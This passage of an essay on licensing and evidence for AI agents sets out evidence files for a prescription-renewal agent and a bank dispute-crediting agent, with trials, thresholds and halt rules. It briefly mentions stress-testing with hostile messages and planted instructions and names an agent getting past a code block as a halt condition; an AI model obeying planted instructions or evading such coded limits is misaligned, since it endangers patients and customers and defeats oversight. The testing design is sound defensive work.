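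Regulators could reduce the gap without lowering the standard. Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering shared benchmarks, and WSGR reports that independent organisations might keep secret test sets or run some of the tests. A small vendor could start with supervised renewals and collect evidence during reviews that clinicians would have to do anyway. These measures wouldn't help much with a large randomised trial, so small vendors would probably have to run one jointly with several clinics.

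A licensing exam works for people partly because a student who can answer questions about potassium can usually also find a potassium result and notice when a record belongs to the wrong patient. An agent may answer the questions very well and fail at the other two tasks. A small model has already beaten GPT-4's 2023 score on questions from the US licensing exam, so Bergman's first step would probably exclude few current models. The Chamber asks the FDA to test defined tasks instead of "competency", a word it dislikes because it implies general human-like ability.

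Running many copies of the same agent also affects the risk. A blind spot that affects one patient in 1,000 would affect two people if a doctor with 2,000 patients had it, and 5,000 if an agent serving 5 million patients did. A second doctor might notice the first one's mistake, but a second copy of the agent probably wouldn't. But a vendor can correct every copy overnight, and testers can give an agent thousands of dangerous cases before it serves any patients, which no medical school could do with a student.

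A licence that lasts a year makes little sense for a product that may change next week. Bergman says that clinical risk "lives at the deployment layer". His proposal would work better if the licence covered one configured agent and lapsed whenever the vendor changed the model or tools without passing agreed tests. The threat of losing a licence won't make software more careful, so the penalty has to be large enough to change what the vendor or hospital does.

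### Where the three questions still work for agents

The IMDRF's three questions are a good way to find what is missing from a vendor's evidence. A renewal agent may apply a bad rule correctly, apply a good rule incorrectly, or apply a good rule correctly without helping anyone. Each of these faults needs its own study. In the Nairobi trial, clinicians' treatment plans improved without a clear effect on patients, so evidence of better decisions is not enough to show better outcomes. The questions also apply to disputes, where a bank can follow its rules correctly and still leave honest customers waiting.

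Agents put the scheme under strain in four places.

**Unbounded inputs.** Analytical validation assumes that testers can describe the inputs. For an agent that reads free text, some requests will always be new. Testers can estimate how many with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed:

share of future requests of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ requests tested

If 60 kinds of request appear only once in a sample of 3,000, about 2% of future requests will be of a kind the testers never saw. At 40 requests a day, that is about four in a working week. This estimate depends on how finely the testers sort requests into kinds, so it is only a rough guide.

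The clinic can limit the problem by restricting what the agent may do. A patient can write anything, but the renewal agent can only renew the same prescription or refer the patient. Conventional code can then check the conditions for renewal, whatever the conversation was about. It would be much harder to establish the analytical validity of an agent that could order any drug.

N41 describes evidence about software that stays the same between releases. An agent's language model can change, and the three kinds of evidence then go out of date at different speeds. A new model doesn't alter the connection between kidney function and potassium, but it calls the agent's analytical validity into question at every step. An earlier trial's result may still hold if the benefit came from faster renewals, but perhaps not if it came from the way the old model talked to patients.

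An agent's actions can change the data it will later rely on. Suppose patients used to visit the clinic for each prescription renewal, and a nurse checked their blood pressure and took a blood sample. Once the agent renews prescriptions without a visit, fewer patients come in. If 10% of records lacked a recent kidney test during the shadow run and 30% lack one a year later, the agent must refer three times as many people for that reason. Its analytical validity now depends partly on the effects of using it, which a shadow run can't reveal.

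"Valid clinical association" has little meaning for an administrative agent, such as one that books appointments, because there is no condition for its output to match. The hospital should instead check whether the rules behind the agent's actions serve their purpose, for example whether its booking rules get urgent patients seen in time. If the agent books a patient with chest pain for three weeks later, the consequences may be severe, even though the software might never count as a medical device. The hospital should therefore base its evidence requirements on what could go wrong, not on the product's legal category.

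### An evidence file for the renewal agent

A clinic could keep a short evidence file for each agent, listing each claim about the agent with the study that supports it, the permission it justifies and a reason to stop the agent. The example here covers renewing prescriptions without changes for adults with stable high blood pressure, excluding anyone who is pregnant or has kidney disease. Conventional code blocks a renewal if the last kidney test is too old or abnormal. The thresholds are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them.

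| Claim | Study and sample | Illustrative threshold | What the agent may then do | What halts use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The renewal rule is safe | Guidelines and the clinic's records of past renewals | A named doctor can justify every limit | Enter testing | New evidence against one of the limits |
| The agent takes every required step | 300 different invented cases, ten runs each, with faulty tools and hostile messages | No serious error in any run | Run in shadow | The agent gets past a block in the code |
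| Its decisions are sound on real cases | 300 dangerous past cases, then 4,740 renewals in shadow across ten clinics | No serious error in the past cases and at most one in shadow | Send up to five renewals a day per clinic in a trial, with a clinician checking each the same day | A renewal despite pregnancy or dangerous potassium |
| Patients do as well as before | One-year randomised trial with 390 patients in each group | Average blood pressure less than 3 points worse, allowing for chance | Send renewals throughout the intended use | Clearly worse control, or more patients running out of tablets |
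| Serious errors stay rare | Nightly tests, expert review and hospital records pooled across clinics | No more than one serious error in each block of 3,000 renewals | Continue for a year, then reapply | Two serious errors in a block, or an unapproved model change |

The shadow run allows one serious error so that it doesn't reject too many good agents. Ten clinics that each see 29 suitable renewals a day would need just over three weeks to complete the run.

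The trial includes the patients the agent refers and lasts a year, so that any fall in clinic visits has time to affect the records. It is too small to detect a slight rise in hospital admissions, so the code keeps blocking risky renewals after the trial ends.

The rule about blocks of 3,000 assumes that the clinics find every serious error. If they do, an agent with a true error rate of one in 10,000 has about a 4% chance of triggering a halt in a block, while an agent whose rate has risen to one in 500 has a 98% chance. If reviewers find only half the errors, the clinics would do better to halt after finding one. After a halt, clinicians take over the queue, and the clinics trace everyone who received a similar renewal.

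### An evidence file for the dispute agent

The dispute agent pays or refers claims of up to $25 and can't reject any. The payment system limits it to 50 credits a day. These thresholds are illustrative too.

| Claim | Study and sample | Illustrative threshold | What the agent may then do | What halts use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crediting rule separates good claims from false ones | 2,000 closed claims, fully investigated | At most 2% of the claims it credits are false | Enter testing | Fraudsters adapt to the rule |
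| The agent credits the right account once | 300 different invented claims, ten runs each, with lost confirmations and planted instructions | No wrong account, double payment or credit above the limit | Run in shadow | Any credit above the limit |
| It copes with live claims | 1,000 claims in shadow | No wrong account and no claim left past its deadline | Pay up to $1,250 a day in a trial | A double payment, or a payment to the wrong account |
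| Honest customers are better off | Randomised trial with 6,200 claims in each group | More valid claims credited within two days, and missed deadlines up by less than half a percentage point | Handle all eligible claims under the same limits | A backlog that threatens legal deadlines |
| Losses and delays stay acceptable | Daily account checks, and full investigation of a random sample of claims | False claims stay below 3% of credits | Continue, with a review every six months | A cluster of linked claims, or an unapproved model change |

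If the agent credits 1,400 of the 2,000 old claims and 28 prove false, the true rate of false credits is probably below 3%. The shadow run can be shorter than the clinic's because the payment limit caps the damage. Even after a run of 1,000 claims with no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 3 per 1,000. That would be hard to accept for prescriptions but is tolerable for $25 payments that the bank can usually correct.

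If the agent credits 70% of its claims, the trial takes about 87 working days. Even if every credit were wrong, the bank would lose at most about $109,000 in that time. The limit doesn't protect customers whose referred claims wait in a queue, so the trial also counts missed deadlines.

To find out whether customers get their money sooner, the bank would also need to investigate some claims in both groups. About 1,500 valid claims per group would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 65% in the share credited within two days.

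Suppose the trial succeeds and the bank wants to raise the limit to $100. The possible loss rises to $5,000 a day, and larger payments may attract more organised fraud. The bank should treat this as a new intended use. It can still rely on the evidence that the agent finds the right account, but it should replay old claims between $25 and $100 and start another limited trial before letting the agent pay claims of that size.
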